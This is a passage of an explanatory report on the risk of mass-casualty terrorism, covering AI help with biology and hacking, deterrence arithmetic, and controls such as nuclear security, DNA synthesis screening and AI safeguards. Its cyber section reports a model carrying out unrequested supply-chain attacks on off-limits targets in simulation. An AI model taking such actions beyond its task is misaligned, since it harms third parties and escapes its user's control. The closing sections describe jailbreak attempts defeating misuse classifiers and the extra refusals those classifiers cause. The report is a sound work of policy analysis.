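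These ratings are decisions about how much protection a model needs. A developer can assign one because it can't rule out a danger, as OpenAI did, so the ratings don't measure how many people have gained access. The June statement is also about actors with money and staff. These groups are missing fewer things than a novice is, so a model that fills one gap may be enough to make a project work. A group like Aum Shinrikyo might benefit more from good technical advice than a thousand lone extremists with no equipment would.

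Outsiders have checked some of these findings. Active Site's trial was independent of the developers, although one of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which had no authority over the design. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that major models could reliably write protocols for building viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times. But no outside group appears to have published a human trial that confirms or contradicts Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5 or Opus 5.5. Readers have to trust the company on those, and it has mixed incentives, because reporting that a model is dangerous invites regulation but can also be good advertising for the model's capabilities.

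Britain has since announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of its aims is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The lab could make outside testing easier, but its independence may be harder to establish if two of the companies with the most at stake supply up to two-thirds of its money.

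### Cyber capability is not a doomsday button

AI's progress in hacking is better documented than its progress in biology, partly because testers can run a complete attack in a simulation. On 28 September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on an early version of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked for one, and the targets were off limits. The older GPT-5.6 Sol carried out such attacks in 6.3 per cent of runs. OpenAI had already rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level.

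An AI model that can break into computers could do immense damage, but someone who used one to take over a thousand company networks would have no obvious way to kill large numbers of people. Attacks on hospitals and power grids would be more dangerous, but engineers can usually repair these systems, and an outage does not spread from person to person as a disease does. In an interview in *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI* (Stone, 2023), Gary Ackerman imagines terrorists hacking an AI that controls nuclear weapons, which could happen only if a government had first given an AI that control.

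The institute's finding is more relevant to accidents than to extremists. If a model attacks targets that its user never chose, the user's willingness to do harm no longer limits the damage. In the survival formula, such a model adds to the accident rate, which may already exceed the rate of deliberate use.

### AI in place of accomplices

Ackerman calls AI a "force multiplier" and says that an individual or small group could hardly ever destroy humanity without one. He and Kallenborn worried less about lone omnicidal agents partly because such agents would need help, and very few people would agree to give it. AI could weaken that protection by reducing how many helpers they need.

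The earlier example of a recruiter, whom anyone who refuses may report to the police, shows how much difference this could make. The chance of finding every partner before anybody reports the plan depends on how many are needed:

| Human partners needed | Chance if half of people would agree | Chance if one in 100 would agree |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68% | 1 in 14,000 |
| 3 | 75% | 1 in 1,300 |
| 2 | 83% | 1 in 120 |
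| 1 | 91% | 1 in 11 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

If AI replaced three of the four partners, the chance would rise only from 68 to 91 per cent for a recruiter with a popular cause. For a recruiter whose cause appeals to one person in a hundred, it would become about 1,300 times as high. The figures are invented, but the pattern would hold for any similar ones. AI accomplices would most help people whose aims are so extreme that almost nobody would join them, who are also the people most likely to want a real doomsday button.

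Skill and motive have also tended to belong to different people. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of a research group on long-term risks, says most people don't want to commit terrorism. The article adds that those who do rarely have deep biological expertise. A loner who could never have persuaded a virologist to help could ask an AI model the same questions.

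So far, AI can mostly replace accomplices who do desk work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents, models that carry out a series of steps using software tools, on tasks that require both biology and programming. The leading agents matched or exceeded human experts. In one demonstration, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports a much larger project in which GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent.

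Robots could eventually replace accomplices who do laboratory work too, but today's advanced robotic laboratories belong to organizations whose staff might notice what a customer is making. Staff at commercial laboratories that take contract work might also notice. According to SFist, chatbots can help to coordinate orders to such laboratories. A plotter who used several firms would not need to recruit fellow believers, but staff at each firm could become suspicious.

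Chan and colleagues expect different attackers to gain different things. Lone actors get information and help with mistakes, but their own skill still limits them in the laboratory. Groups can act on better information because they have more people and equipment. Insiders may gain in a more dangerous way, since they already have a laboratory and permission to use it. A model could replace the colleagues they would otherwise have to ask for advice, who might become suspicious of odd questions, as Ivins's colleagues could have.

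In October 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological-weapons project, bought materials for one or released a pathogen. The article was about agents acting independently, so it does not rule out a person secretly using one as an assistant.

Developers train AI models to refuse dangerous requests, and they can also monitor accounts and report users to the police. A refusal built into a widely used model can stop many plotters, including those who could have found a human partner for an ordinary crime, whereas one person's refusal to help stops only one plot. But a plotter can ask a model repeatedly at little risk if nobody is monitoring the account, while each approach to a person could lead to an arrest. A method that gets past a model's safeguards can also work for everyone who learns it,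 and models that people can run on their own computers may have no working safeguards.

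## Whether people willing to cause mass death can be deterred

Fear of arrest stops only people who care what happens to them, and after the attacks of September 2001 many American officials doubted that terrorists cared. Davis and Jenkins (2002), in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, called deterrence "both too limiting and too naive" for the war on terrorism and recommended a wider range of pressures, from co-opting people to crushing them. Trager and Zagorcheva (2006), in *Deterring Terrorism*, replied that the sceptics had pictured a suicide attacker moments before an attack, when almost nothing could change his mind. An attack takes months or years to prepare and needs many people, most of whom have something to lose.

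Deterrence by punishment threatens attackers with penalties after the act, while deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. Which of them works depends on what the attacker wants.

### When an attack looks worth trying

Suppose an agent believes that an attack has a chance s of succeeding. Success is worth B to the agent, failure costs F, and the attempt itself costs c in money and effort. The agent acts if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

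sB > (1 − s)F + c

Rearranging this gives the lowest chance of success at which the attack seems worth trying:

s* = (F + c) / (B + F)

The units are arbitrary, and so are the numbers below:

| Value of success (B) | Cost of failure (F) | Cost of trying (c) | Lowest acceptable chance of success (s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 100 | 50 | 1 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 5% |
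| 100 | 0 | 20 | 20% |

An agent with nothing to lose will act on a one in a hundred chance of success, while one who dreads failure will wait until the chance is about one in three. The second agent may still act on a lower chance if they value success so much that even a heavy penalty seems small by comparison.

F also depends on the chance of getting caught. If the police identify one failed attacker in five, a penalty of 50 gives an expected penalty of only 10. Identifying every failed attacker would raise the threshold from 10 to 34 per cent without harsher sentences.

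Nobody plans an attack with this formula, and extremists can badly misjudge their chances. But deterrence requires "much less than full rationality", as the political scientist Robert Jervis put it (quoted by Trager and Zagorcheva). What attackers stand to lose and how likely they are to succeed only have to influence their decision somewhat. The formula therefore fits a group that plans for years much better than it fits a person acting on a delusion.

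If an attack kills everyone, nobody is left to punish the attacker. The threat of punishment can therefore deter only someone who fears being punished after a failed attack. Someone indifferent to prison and death has almost no such fear, so other people can influence the decision to attack mainly by making the attack harder or more likely to fail.

### Punishing the attacker

An attack that falls short of extinction leaves survivors who can retaliate, so success has a price too. If the survivors have a chance a of identifying the attacker and then inflict a punishment R, success is worth only B − aR. The threshold becomes:

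s* = (F + c) / (B + F − aR)

If the agent with a 10 per cent threshold also faces a punishment of 90 for a successful attack, the threshold rises with the share of successful attackers whom survivors identify. It rises to 15 per cent if they identify 40 per cent, to 25 per cent if they identify 73 per cent, and to 48 per cent if they identify 97 per cent. Once the expected punishment, aR, reaches 99, even an attack that was certain to work would not be worth making.

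The threat of punishment works best early in a plot, when success is a distant prospect and a modest threat can outweigh it. Trager and Zagorcheva point out that the organizers of the 2001 attacks spent about five years recruiting people and arranging money, visas and flying lessons. With B at 100 and c at 1, a plotter who sees a 5 per cent chance of success will give up if the penalty for failure is a little over 4. Once the chance has risen to 50 per cent, the penalty has to reach 98.

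But a threat deters a group only if the group would suffer more for attacking than for holding back. Davis and Jenkins observed that the United States was trying to eradicate the groups it wanted to deter, and that the groups knew it. A group that expects to be destroyed whatever it does has very little more to lose by attacking. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders, who expected police raids, were close to this position when they attacked the subway.

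Governments that match their response to the scale of an attack can still threaten a heavier response to a worse one. Trager and Zagorcheva think Israel and Hezbollah limited their conflict in this way after 1996, when Hezbollah agreed not to attack targets inside Israel and Israel agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians, although the two kept fighting in southern Lebanon. Similarly, a group that already uses car bombs has a reason not to use a pathogen if doing so would bring a far heavier response.

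A quiet period is weak evidence that a threat has worked. The group may be saving its strength for a bigger attack, a possibility that Trager and Zagorcheva call temporary deterrence. Evidence from targeted killings is also hard to interpret. The political scientist Alex Wilner found in 2010 that Taliban attacks became less successful and less professional after coalition forces killed four of the group's leaders in Afghanistan. Fear may have contributed to the decline, but the loss of experienced commanders would also have contributed.

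### Threatening what the attacker values

People who are willing to die for a cause can still fear harm to the cause itself. Trager and Zagorcheva's main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a Muslim separatist group in the southern Philippines that had cooperated with al-Qaeda and its regional ally Jemaah Islamiah. After 2001, the American and Philippine governments threatened to put the group on the US terrorist list. The American ambassador also warned that the group's region would lose $30 million in aid unless the group cut its ties with Jemaah Islamiah. In November 2002 the group promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of the two networks, and it later gave the army intelligence about other militants.

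Force achieved less against Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group in the same region. A joint operation in 2002 killed several hundred of its members but left most of its leaders alive, and its fighters moved to another island.

The threat worked on the larger group because the two governments could accept much of what the group wanted. The group signed a peace agreement in 2014, and its chairman became head of a new autonomous region in 2019. If two sides want exactly opposite things, they have nothing to bargain over. Trager and Zagorcheva put only parts of al-Qaeda in this category. An omnicidal agent also belongs there, since it would reject any settlement that leaves people alive.

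Governments have also considered threatening terrorists' families. Davis and Jenkins recommend at least ending the rewards some families receive. They also discuss withholding travel and business privileges from families, but concede that this may be unfair. Most relatives have done nothing wrong. Trager and Zagorcheva warn that threats against families or communities could easily increase support for the terrorists.

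Davis and Jenkins made the more unusual proposal of warning people in the Middle East that a contagious disease used in a biological attack on America would spread to their own countries and kill enormous numbers there. Members of their research team disagreed about the idea. The warning could frighten a group whose supporters would be among the dead, although the group might respond by choosing an agent that does not spread. It would encourage someone who wants everybody to die, and publicity can also suggest the method to people who had not thought of it.

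### States that might supply a weapon

Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that a government would not avoid retaliation by giving a nuclear weapon to terrorists and denying involvement. A leader who did not fear retaliation could launch the weapon directly, so giving it to terrorists makes sense only if the source is likely to stay hidden.

A study examined records of more than 18,000 terrorist attacks between 1998 and 2008. Investigators identified the perpetrators of fewer than half of them. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), they did so for 40 per cent of attacks that killed at most four people and 73 per cent of those that killed more than 100. When an attack killed ten or more people in the United States or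 a major ally, investigators identified the perpetrators 97 per cent of the time.

Investigators would then have to identify the government behind the group. Lieber and Press expect this to be easy, because few governments sponsor terrorism and most groups have only one or two sponsors. In 2013 they counted Pakistan as the only sponsor with a bomb or enough material for one. But the United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors in 2017, and by 2025 Iran had uranium that it could have enriched further for several bombs. Even so, a country's leaders would be risking its survival if the weapon were traced to them.

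Christine Leah, reviewing the work in *Article Review 25* (2013), found it persuasive but noted that it assumes a state is the source. The case of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad, shows that an individual could be. Thieves are another possible source. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), terrorists are more likely to seek nuclear material than to obtain a finished weapon.

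Levi, in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, distinguishes transfers that a government authorizes from failures of its security. Since North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the United States has said it would hold any state that helped terrorists get nuclear weapons "fully accountable". According to the Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, it is highly contentious whether this threat should cover careless states such as Pakistan. The threat could persuade a government to guard its material better, but it could also lead the government to keep quiet about a theft when other countries most needed a warning.

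The threat of retaliation is also hard to believe when the careless state has a large arsenal. Global Security Review gives the example of a Moldovan lawyer who tried to sell highly enriched uranium in 2011. Forensic analysis found that the uranium very probably came from Russia, but no country was going to attack Russia over it.

Davis and Jenkins wanted the United States to punish even governments that only tolerated such terrorists, and to act on weaker evidence than it would usually require. Guilty governments would find it harder to escape punishment, but innocent ones would be more likely to be punished by mistake. Fear that Iraq would secretly give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists was a major argument for invading it in 2003, and the invaders found no stockpiles of them. Governments that expect to be attacked on suspicion alone also have less reason to avoid helping or tolerating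 terrorists.

### Tracing a pathogen

The figures for bombs and shootings may be a poor guide to attacks with diseases. An outbreak can look natural, people may fall ill far from where it began, and dangerous microbes exist in nature and in many laboratories. By contrast, nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion for a natural event, and only a few countries make the material for one.

In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, and made 751 people ill. They were testing a way to keep voters at home during a local election. Health officials investigated the outbreak but blamed food handlers. The truth came out about a year later, after the guru fell out with his deputies and publicly accused them. The anthrax letters of 2001 were obviously an attack, yet the FBI took almost seven years to settle on a suspect.

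Covid-19 shows that the origin of an outbreak can long remain uncertain despite worldwide attention. In June 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group reported that most of the available evidence pointed to a spillover from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had not supplied much of the information the group had requested. Five months earlier, the CIA had judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence. The case suggests that a government could obstruct an investigation for years, though it does not suggest that anyone released the virus on purpose.

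Genetic analysis may help trace engineered DNA to its maker. In a 2020 competition, researchers trained software to recognize which laboratory had designed a piece of DNA. The best entries included the right laboratory among their top ten guesses about 95 per cent of the time. A list of ten suspects may be enough to start an investigation, but not to justify a war. The software also learned from laboratories' earlier designs, so it would be much less useful against someone with no earlier work.

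Ordinary detective work could matter more than forensic science in identifying attackers. In International Security's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a summary of their argument, Lieber and Press say most past successes came from intercepted calls, informants and tips from allies. These methods would also work against a group or government that used a pathogen, since several people would know about the plan, but a lone attacker has no accomplice who could become an informant and no sponsor to punish.

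States have so much to lose that even an imperfect ability to trace attacks may deter them. If a government would gain 100 from a successful attack and lose 1,000 from retaliation, a 10 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to offset the gain. But that 10 per cent is the chance that another country actually strikes back, and few leaders would start a war on evidence that left them 90 per cent unsure.

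### Turning supporters against mass killing

In *Deterring the Undeterrable* (2011), Wilner adds delegitimization to punishment and denial. Delegitimization means attacking the beliefs that make mass killing seem justified, so that the attacker values success less, which lowers B in the rule. If B falls from 100 to 50, an agent with an F of 10 needs an 18 per cent chance of success instead of 10. An agent with nothing to lose needs 2 per cent instead of 1, which is hardly any protection. To stop that person, delegitimization would have to convince them that success would be worth nothing.

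NSI (2024) lists popularity, legitimacy, prestige and cohesion among the things that violent groups value and opponents can threaten. Some groups clearly worry about losing them. In 2005 Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, al-Qaeda's commander in Iraq, warning that filmed killings of hostages were losing Muslims' support. That November, Zarqawi's bombers attacked three hotels in Amman and killed about 60 people. In Pew's surveys, the share of Jordanians with at least some confidence in Osama bin Laden fell from about 60 per cent in 2005 to 24 per cent in 2006.

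The attackers lost support through their own actions, so the polls don't show that a government could cause the same loss. The loss of support did not end the killing. Zarqawi's organization survived his death in 2006 and later became Islamic State, which advertised its cruelty.

Religious authority may be a better way to deter believers, because punishment after death is the only kind that could follow a successful attempt to kill everyone. Davis and Jenkins say a would-be martyr's willingness depends on several beliefs, including that the act is righteous, that heaven will reward it and that loved ones will not suffer unreasonably. A respected cleric can dispute the first two. In 2003 the Saudi cleric Nasir al-Fahd published a treatise that permitted the use of weapons of mass destruction against the United States. Later that year, after the Saudi authorities had arrested him, he withdrew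 several of his rulings on television. Jihadists evidently thought the use of such weapons needed a religious ruling, but a retraction from a prisoner is unlikely to convince many of them.

Delegitimization requires an audience whose opinion the attacker respects. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest that someone who destroys humanity might be sending a message to God, nature, a future species or aliens. Such an attacker may have no audience whose disapproval could deter them. But even members of an extreme community can condemn an attack, as moderators of a Reddit forum for efilists did after the 2025 Palm Springs bombing. Reddit then banned the forum, which made the ideas harder to find but also scattered the people best placed to dissuade future attackers.

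### Making the attack fail

Denial does not depend on the attacker fearing death or caring what others think, and Trager and Zagorcheva conclude that it can work on every kind of terrorist group. Davis and Jenkins similarly found that even hardened terrorists dislike operational risk. Someone willing to die in a spectacular attack may see little point in dying in one that fails.

How well a defence deters attackers depends on the kind of gap it leaves. Davis and Jenkins contrast a defence that works unreliably with one that has "open doors". Screening that catches half of all attackers at random halves each attacker's chance of success. But if it catches everyone at one entrance and nobody at another, an attacker who knows this uses the second.

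Defences against disease can work in much the same way whatever the pathogen. Surveillance gives people more time to respond. If cases double every three days, an outbreak detected 30 days sooner will be about a thousand times smaller when it is found. Masks, respirators and cleaner indoor air reduce how many people each patient infects. An outbreak in which each patient infects three others will shrink if these measures prevent more than two-thirds of infections. Vaccines can then protect people for longer, but they take time to make. Scientists designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators did not authorize one for general use until that December.

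The biologist Kevin Esvelt argued in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that countries should stock enough high-quality protective equipment for the workers who supply food, water and power and maintain public order. Such equipment works even before anyone has identified the pathogen. It would also frustrate an attacker who hoped that the collapse of essential services would kill more people than the disease.

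Defences reduce risk even if they deter nobody, because they cut the number of people able to cause mass death. Suppose 10,000 people could release a dangerous pathogen, but defences would contain anything 9,900 of them could make. Only 100 would then have a working doomsday button. At Sotos's rate of one use per ten million holders a year, the median survival time would rise from 700 years to about 70,000.

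Some of the 9,900 would also stop trying. If defences cut an attacker's chance of success from 20 to 5 per cent, someone who will only try with at least a 10 per cent chance would give up, while someone willing to try with a 1 per cent chance would carry on but succeed a quarter as often.

Defenses such as masks and border closures protect best against extinction. Someone who wants to kill everyone fails if one well-prepared island closes its borders in time, but someone who wants to kill thousands may succeed before any laboratory identifies the disease. These defenses also do little against a poison or a microbe that does not spread from person to person.

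A defence can deter attackers only if they know about it, and many overestimate their chances of success. Governments therefore have a reason to publicise their defences, though describing them in detail could reveal gaps. Research on defences can also give more people access to weapons. If the official account is right, this is how the sender of the anthrax letters had access to anthrax.

Bostrom says a period of vulnerability ends when protection against a technology becomes reasonably affordable, and he doubts this will ever happen with nuclear weapons. Affordable protection against disease seems more likely, but governments have funded it inconsistently. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth almost $500 million. mRNA vaccines had been among the fastest to reach the public in 2020. The department said they did not protect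 well enough against respiratory infections. Many vaccine scientists disagreed and warned that the country would respond more slowly to the next pandemic.

### Who could be moved, and by what

The measures suit different people:

| Agent | What could change the decision | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Government that might supply a weapon | Retaliation | It may expect nobody to trace a pathogen |
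| Group with political goals | Threats to those goals, or supporters' disapproval | It may wait and prepare a larger attack |
| Cult that expects to survive | Doubt that its members would be safe | Members may trust in divine protection |
| Person who wants everyone dead | Defences that make extinction very unlikely | The person may misjudge the odds or settle for fewer deaths |
| Person in a passing crisis | Delay, or somebody else in the room | A person with a weapon at hand needs very little time |
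| Financier or supplier | Prison, or the loss of money and reputation | The person may not know what the plot is for |

Financiers and suppliers may be the easiest to deter, because many of them don't share the final aim. For example, a supplier who values success at 10 and would lose 50 if caught will refuse unless the chance of success is above 85 per cent. A leader who values success at 100 and faces the same loss would accept a 34 per cent chance. Davis and Jenkins describe wealthy backers who supported al-Qaeda while "living the good life". Trager and Zagorcheva recommend spending more on finding such people after an attack than justice alone would require, since each arrest is also a warning to other potential donors.

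Small deterrent effects on each helper can add up. If a plot needs five helpers and the threat of prison leaves each with an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the leader has about a 33 per cent chance of recruiting all five.

A helper who doesn't know the plot's real purpose has no reason to fear punishment, but might go to the police after learning the truth. Others may want to leave, but Davis and Jenkins note that people who become disillusioned with a violent group often have no easy way out, and leaders who counsel restraint risk being killed as traitors. Police can make reporting more likely by offering protection and a lighter sentence to anyone who reports a plot early. The offer becomes less useful as AI replaces human helpers, and it has no effect on a plot that only one person knows about.

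## Whether access can be controlled, and at what cost

A plot that only one person knows about has no accomplice for the police to arrest or win over. Other people can still stop it by keeping the plotter from getting something the attack needs. Controls on access try to do this, but each one blocks only certain steps and binds only certain people:

| Control | Step it blocks | Who must comply | What is known of its effect | Where coverage ends |
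|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material security | Getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Governments and nuclear sites | No known non-state group has had a bomb, though the scarcity of material also explains this | Military stocks, which the main treaty leaves out |
| Two-person rules | Misusing a weapon or material from inside | Weapons crews and some laboratory staff | Little direct evidence | Pairs who act together, and leaders who can act alone |
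| Laboratory staff screening | Getting a job with dangerous pathogens | Laboratories that hold listed pathogens | It excludes some people, but nobody knows how many would have attacked | Other pathogens, and countries with weaker rules |
| DNA synthesis screening | Buying dangerous genetic material | In the US, federally funded buyers and their suppliers | Good results in software tests, but no count of attacks prevented | Private buyers, and countries without a binding rule |
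| Restricted access to AI models | Getting expert advice or hacking ability | Developers of closed models, mostly by choice | It stops most attempts in tests | Models that anyone can download |

### Guards, locks and a second person

Nuclear weapons are the easiest to control because nobody can build one without material that only a large industry can make. Governments have reduced the number of countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material from about 50 in the early 1990s to 22 today. Countries that have given up their stocks no longer have to guard them.

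A treaty amendment in force since 2016 requires member states to protect civilian nuclear material against theft and sabotage. But the treaty does not cover military stocks, which hold more than four-fifths of the world's weapons-usable material, and governments seldom let outsiders check how well they guard these stocks.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has recorded more than 4,000 incidents since 1993 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was lost, stolen or otherwise out of control. Very few involved material that could fuel a bomb, and most of those involved tiny amounts. But security can fail even at the best-guarded sites. In July 2012 three peace activists who only wanted to protest, one of them an 82-year-old nun, reached the outside wall of the building in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States stores highly enriched uranium.

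Guards and fences do not stop people who work inside, so the American military uses a two-person rule. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each member of the pair must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. If one officer in 1,000 were willing to misuse a weapon, and the two members of a pair decided independently, both would be willing in only one pair in a million.

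Colleagues' willingness to do harm is not always independent. In 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed the Indian prime minister together because both were angry about the army's assault on the Sikhs' holiest shrine. Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, use the case in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) to warn organizations against assuming that their staff are safe. If one officer in 1,000 were willing, and that officer's partner had a one in ten chance of being willing too, one pair in 10,000 would be dangerous, a hundred times as many as if their willingness were independent.

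People also check less carefully when they think somebody else has checked. In August 2007 an American bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed missiles that its crew believed were unarmed. For about 36 hours nobody realized that the warheads were missing, although several people should have noticed. The two-person rule, like the rule for airline cockpits, probably prevents some disasters, but fewer than multiplying the probabilities suggests. It doesn't bind an American president, who can order a strike alone.

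### Screening laboratory staff

Dangerous pathogens are harder to guard than uranium because a tiny sample can be grown into a large one, and hospitals and laboratories need to work with them. The United States therefore requires anyone who wants to work with a listed pathogen to pass an FBI check for serious convictions, links to terrorism and certain other grounds for exclusion. Since 2012, laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens have also had to assess whether each worker is reliable, and keep doing so after hiring.

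The continuing assessment is aimed at people such as Bruce Ivins. If the official account of the anthrax letters is right, a check for criminal convictions would not have stopped him. His colleagues or doctors would have had to report his condition, and his employer would have had to act on it. Such a system can discourage people from seeking treatment, because they may fear losing their jobs.

The rules have made research more expensive. Beatrice Dias and colleagues (2010) studied American research on anthrax and Ebola before and after Congress tightened the law in 2001 and 2002, and found that the cost per published paper rose two- to fivefold. Part of the increase may have come from the surge in funding after the anthrax letters, since additional money often produces less research per dollar than the first grants did. The number of papers and researchers still grew, so the rules did not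 drive scientists out of the field. But much of this research is meant to produce vaccines and treatments, and slowing it down could lead to more deaths in a later outbreak.

Governments can also restrict the research itself, which reduces the number of people with access and the number of possible accidents. On 28 July 2026 the White House released a policy that limits "dangerous gain-of-function" research and certain research abroad. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and it is dangerous when it could make a pathogen more harmful. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that officials will now judge projects by their possible consequences instead of a limited list of pathogens. This can catch an unlisted danger, but scientists will find it harder to predict which projects officials will allow.

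Few other governments have comparable rules. The Global Health Security Index, which compares countries' readiness for epidemics, reported in 2021 that 94 per cent of countries had no national oversight of research that people could misuse.

### Screening orders for DNA

A person without a job in such a laboratory might try to buy genetic material instead. Companies make DNA to order from sequences customers send. Suppliers that screen orders check who the customer is and use software to look for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software flags an order, staff ask why the customer needs it before deciding whether to fill it.

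For years American suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids screened orders only by choice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts that the government published voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. On 29 April 2024 the White House issued a new framework, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Anyone who received federal money for life-science research would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework's screening rules, though suppliers would mostly attest to their own compliance.

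The requirement was due to begin in spring 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on biological research that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They missed the deadline by 15 months, and in the meantime suppliers did not know which rules they would have to follow. In June 2026 scientists, security experts and former White House officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for mandatory screening.

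From 13 October 2026, DNA suppliers were supposed to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on an official list. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this.

The replacement finally came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes. Federally funded researchers may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software and the suppliers instead of relying on the suppliers' assurances. An institution that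 breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. The 2024 framework advised manufacturers to build screening into these machines, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The new policy requires the machines to block any job that verified screening software has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

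The government is phasing the policy in, so most of it had not yet taken effect in December 2026, and it will not be in full force until October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes scientists who welcomed the policy with reservations. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse but would create a great deal of extra work for universities' biosafety officers.

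The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Many will be screened anyway, because a supplier that serves both covered and uncovered customers may find it simpler to check everyone. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for checks that its competitors skip. 王 also quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who objects that the policy misses the many synthesizers already in use, and that making DNA from scratch is only one route to a dangerous pathogen.

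Congress could extend screening to the whole American market, and a law would be harder for a future president to undo. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in January. It would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. The House has a similar bill. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress.

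The British government published screening guidance in October 2024, but suppliers do not have to follow it. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to keep their American customers. That seems likely for large exporters, but a small company that sells only in its own country would not have that incentive.

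### What screening can and cannot stop

Nobody has published a count of attacks that DNA screening has prevented. An attacker who expects a refusal may never place an order, and most flagged orders come from legitimate scientists. Tests of screening software give some idea of how well it works. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers found weaknesses in several screening tools, and the developers updated most of the tools. The updated versions flagged, on average, 97 per cent of the test sequences that the team thought most likely to be dangerous. That figure doesn't apply to suppliers that don't screen orders.

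*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen their orders and customers, and 90 per cent should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and 90 per cent of those did it well, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would face effective screening 72 per cent of the time.

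An attacker who knew which suppliers were careless would order from them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want governments and companies to withhold information that could reveal which suppliers might let an order through. This secrecy would also keep honest customers and outside researchers from identifying careless suppliers. A body such as NIST could reduce that problem by testing suppliers and showing the results only to regulators and the suppliers themselves.

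Screening works best against an outsider with no other source of material. It would hardly affect an insider whose laboratory already has the pathogen, or a government with its own synthesizers.

### Restricting what AI models will do

AI models supply knowledge, which comes before obtaining materials. Developers who keep a model on their own computers can control its use in several ways, and most combine them.

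The first safeguard is refusal training, in which developers give the model examples of dangerous requests and reward it for declining them, until it also declines similar requests it hasn't seen. This costs little and applies to every user. But the knowledge remains in the model, and a vaccine researcher may ask exactly the same question as a would-be attacker, in which case the model usually can't tell them apart.

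Misuse classifiers are separate AI systems that examine the user's request and the model's answer, and block the exchange if it appears dangerous. When someone finds a weakness, a developer can retrain a classifier quickly without changing the main model. In early 2025 Anthropic tested its classifiers against 10,000 computer-generated attempts to make a model answer forbidden questions. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

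The classifiers made the model about 24 per cent more expensive to run, and it refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would turn away another 380,000. The 4.4 per cent figure is an average over single attempts, and a determined person can make many. In a public challenge soon afterwards, four of several hundred participants defeated every stage of the test.

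In verified-user programmes, a developer relaxes some restrictions for users who prove their identity and usually their employer or purpose. This reduces the harm that refusals do to legitimate research, much as customer checks do for DNA orders. But the programmes favour people at well-known institutions over independent researchers and scientists in poorer countries, and an insider with malicious plans would pass the checks.

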